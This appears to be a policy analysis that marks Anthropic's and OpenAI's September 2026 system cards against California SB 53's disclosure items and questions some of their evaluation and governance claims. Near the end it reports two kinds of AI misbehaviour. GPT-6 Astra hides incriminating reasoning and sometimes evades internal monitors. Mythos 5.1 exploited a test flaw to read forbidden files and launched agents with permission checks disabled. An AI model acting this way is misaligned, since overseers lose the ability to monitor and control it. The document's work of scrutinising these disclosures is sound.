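Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, a defence that doesn't depend on companies changing their behaviour straight away. Without published frameworks, The Midas Project could not have compared OpenAI's promise with its release, and legislators would know less about which promises are too vague to enforce. Several contributors to the paper have since moved, including Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

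That defence weakens over time if legislators never use the evidence. It also depends on evidence about developers' conduct, such as how often a safety test delays or stops a release, and the state laws require developers to disclose little of this.

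## Worked example: marking a model release against the California list

The easiest of these checks is whether a developer has published what the law lists, and anyone can do it with a system card and a copy of SB 53. For a large frontier developer, the list has eleven items: seven basic facts and four summaries. Two releases make a fair test because they came from different companies, two days apart, under the same law. Anthropic issued its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI issued its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

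Neither model is the latest of its kind. Anthropic has since released a successor (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Google announced another frontier model on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The same eleven questions apply to these newer models.

### Rules for the marking

An item is "found" if the card itself contains the information, and "by link" if the card only links to another page for it. "Not found" is a more serious result, so a marker should use it only after searching everything the developer published with the release, including appendices and product pages.

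The table covers the contents list and first 14 pages of Anthropic's card, and OpenAI's card from the change log to the outside tests in section 5.2. If an item isn't in those parts, its entry is "open", meaning someone still has to look for it in the rest of the card and on the company's website.

The table also assumes that both models exceed California's compute threshold. Anthropic writes on page 12 that its Frontier Compliance Framework is for models that "fall under applicable regulatory regimes", but doesn't say there whether this model is one of them.

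None of the entries shows that a company broke the law. They are based only on public documents, and two cards are too few to judge other releases by.

| SB 53 item | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (card of 1 September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (card of 3 September 2026, last changed 29 September) |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic facts** | | |
| Developer's website | Found: cover | Found: the card is a page on OpenAI's site |
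| Way to contact the developer | By link: p. 12, to the Support page | Open |
| Release date | Found: cover date | Found: section 1 |
| Languages supported | Found, but disputable: p. 11 | Open |
| Types of output | Found: p. 11, text only | Open; section 4.2 covers image input |
| Intended uses | Found, thinly: p. 2, "general use" | Open |
| General restrictions on use | By link: p. 12, to the Usage Policy | Open |
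| **Summaries** | | |
| Catastrophic risk assessments | Found: p. 2 | Found for cyberattacks: section 1; biology open |
| Results | Found: p. 2 | Found for cyberattacks: section 1; biology open |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Found: pp. 2 and 13 | Found: sections 1 and 5.2 |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Found, but disputable: pp. 2 and 13 | Found: section 3 |

The opening sections of OpenAI's card contain at least part of all four summaries, which are harder to write, but only two of the seven basic facts. The other five facts would take about five lines, and a company that has them on a product page could copy them to the top of the card in a few minutes.

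OpenAI's release date is clear, since it writes "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra" under a publication date of 3 September. Anthropic's needed some interpretation. The cover of its card has a date but doesn't label it as the release date, and the card covers two products with different timing, so a single date can't cover both. Fable 5.1 was for everyone, while Anthropic planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for vetted users only "in the near future".

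A marker also has to record which version of a card the marks refer to. SB 53 requires the report on or before the day of release, but OpenAI changed the 3 September Astra card on three later days that month. It corrected health test scores from a misconfigured evaluation, removed a chart comparing metrics, and added appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a line of agents called dots.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the card's summary on a separate page with the same date, so it adds no evidence for any item.

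### Three items that could go either way

AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires developers to disclose "the languages supported by the frontier model". Anthropic writes that Claude is multilingual, usually answers in the user's language, and varies in quality between languages. A lenient marker would accept this, since a model trained on much of the internet has no clear list of supported languages. A strict marker would object that it names no languages, and that a Welsh speaker couldn't tell whether to rely on the model.

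The strict reading is closer to the statute's wording. Anthropic also reports multilingual test results, starting on page 199, but the languages it tested are not necessarily the ones it supports. The company could settle the matter by naming the languages in which it has checked quality and adding that others may work less well.

The second doubtful item is the restrictions on use. On page 12, Anthropic links to its Usage Policy, which sets out prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. SB 53 requires a report "containing" the restrictions and has no clause letting a developer incorporate another page by reference. But the link is plainly labelled, and a court might think it absurd to penalize a company for not pasting in a policy that its customers have already accepted.

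The link will be less useful once the policy changes. The card would satisfy both markers if it briefly listed the main prohibitions and linked to a dated copy of the full policy.

Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it would limit access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, at first to a group of testers. That is a restriction on who may use the model and how, but it appeared in a separate, earlier post. A marker shouldn't count it unless the card or a page published with the release confirms that it still applied on 3 September.

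The hardest item to mark is "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework". Only the Frontier Compliance Framework counts here, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Under the heading "RSP evaluations" in the card, Anthropic writes that it tested the model as outlined in both documents. It also writes that it engages outside evaluators as part of the compliance framework, but the law lists that separately, so it can't be one of the "other" steps.

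The best remaining candidate is on page 2, where Anthropic reports that it is releasing Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This is a step that concerns this model, so a lenient marker would count it as a very short summary, but a strict one would ask which requirement of the compliance framework it fulfilled and what else the framework required before the release.

The lenient marker has the better legal argument here, because the statute requires only a summary and sets no minimum length. But on that reading, almost any sentence about a safeguard would pass, so the item does little to make a company account for its own promises.

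OpenAI's answer is much easier to mark, because even a strict marker could match the steps it lists to the requirement it states. Section 3 begins by explaining that the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even when the company uses a model as capable as Astra internally. It then reports that the company encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them, monitored all use of the model with tools, and made the model pass alignment tests before wider internal use.

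### Two evaluation claims under a stricter standard

Both companies have probably published enough about their main test results to satisfy SB 53. To meet the stricter standard, they must give readers the facts needed to judge the conclusion.

Anthropic's central claim about biology is that the model has reached the company's first threshold but not its second. The first, CB-1, means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, means it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic describes the threat well, identifying the kind of attacker and the ability that would matter. It also admits some uncertainty and gives the detailed evidence on pages 17 to 32.

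The summary is weakest on the line between the two thresholds, because it gives no test result that would have counted as "functionally replacing rare expert talent." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises the same objection to Anthropic's next card, even though that card contains plenty of numbers. Its graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but asks how much higher the numbers would have had to be to reach it.

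If Anthropic had announced beforehand that 20 days and a feasibility score of 6 would count as CB-2 (both numbers are invented), readers could see that the model was three-quarters of the way to the threshold on one measure and halfway on the other. Without such numbers, they can see that the scores are rising but can't tell how close the model is to CB-2.

In a test of influence campaigns reported in the September card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards did score within the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are sensible reasons to distrust a high score. But the simulated targets were presumably part of the test's design before anyone ran it, so readers would like to know what result Anthropic would have accepted as conclusive.

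The card is unclear about which version was tested, too. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable on page 2, but as a model that "has no safeguards" on page 12. Anthropic may only mean by the second description that the filters which block dangerous topics are off. But the card also describes a separate "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, so a marker would have to check which version each test used.

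OpenAI writes that it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is better than many published ones in that it covers a large number of tasks, names the comparison model, and uses tasks from real work.

But flags count only detected misbehaviour. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of bad actions multiplied by the share the monitor catches. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, giving 80 flags. Astra would have 40 flags if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor caught the same share, or if it misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught only 40%.

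The second possibility is worth taking seriously because OpenAI reports, a few paragraphs later, that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect on ordinary coding tasks may be small. A reader still needs the monitor's detection rate for each model to tell whether half as many flags means half as much misbehaviour.

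*GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues more broadly that OpenAI's evidence doesn't justify some of its claims about alignment, and that some apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. SB 53 didn't clearly require this useful correction.

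### Two governance claims under a stricter standard

On page 13, Anthropic writes that outside evaluators' input "contributes to our risk determinations" and to its decisions on whether to launch. This satisfies the law's item on outside involvement, especially since Anthropic also names METR as having tested the model's ability to automate AI research. As a claim about governance, though, it is almost impossible to disprove, because it would be true whether an evaluator's warning had delayed the release by a month or an executive had read the warning and ignored it.

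For readers to check this, Anthropic would have to state who decided to release the model, when that person received the evaluators' findings, and whether anything changed as a result. The card's contents list has a heading for Claude's review of its own alignment assessment, but none for the release decision. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings for independent external testing in its overview and in its chapters on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, so readers can at least see which risks outsiders examined without searching the text.

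OpenAI makes a stronger claim in section 3, that internal workloads which did not comply with the new safeguards "were paused until they could be brought into compliance". One non-compliant workload that kept running would prove this false, and the company's logs should show whether there was one. The sentence also discloses that some workloads had been running without the required safeguards, which a careful lawyer might have left out.

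It leaves out how many there were, how long they had run, and what the model could reach in the meantime. The same section describes monitoring that alerts people who can stop a workload "as appropriate", but not who those people are, how fast they must respond, or whether a manager can overrule them. An official could request specific records to fill each of these gaps, which would be much harder with Anthropic's sentence.

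Much of the most useful information in both cards is not covered by any item on the California list. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached, and that in very rare cases internal monitoring caught it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. OpenAI reports that its new model is harder to monitor than the last one. The companies could probably have left these details out of their summaries and still met all eleven items. Everything in the table about Anthropic comes from the first 13 pages of a card with more than 200. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of that card, treats the separate August risk report as highly relevant, but a marker could complete the table without opening that report.
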